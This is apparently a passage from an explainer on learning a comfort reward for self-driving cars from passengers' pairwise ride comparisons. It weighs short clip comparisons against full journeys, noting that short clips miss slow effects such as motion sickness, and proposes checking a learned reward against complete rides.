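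A language model that reads acceleration logs doesn't feel the ride either, so its answers aren't new evidence about comfort.

Passengers can supply that evidence by comparing rides they have felt, but this takes far longer. The 900 backflip comparisons took less than an hour, but comparing 900 separate pairs of ten-minute rides would take 300 hours. If passengers compared each ride with the one before, as exoskeleton wearers did with their walks, it would take about 150. Comparing 900 single stops in the same way would take about 7.5 hours, at 30 seconds per stop including the time to get back up to speed.

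Comparisons of short clips miss anything that builds up slowly, such as motion sickness. Christiano and colleagues found that people's choices between longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame, so the best length depends on which measure matters more. A few seconds on a moving platform may be enough to judge a sudden jolt, but to learn about nausea, a designer probably has to ask passengers at the end of a real journey.

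These methods can be combined. Passengers could first compare short stops to set their personal weights, and the car could then train in a simulator on the resulting reward. A smaller number of complete half-hour rides would show whether people still agree with the reward. If they don't, the designer would use their new comparisons to correct it and would know to look for something the short stops left out.
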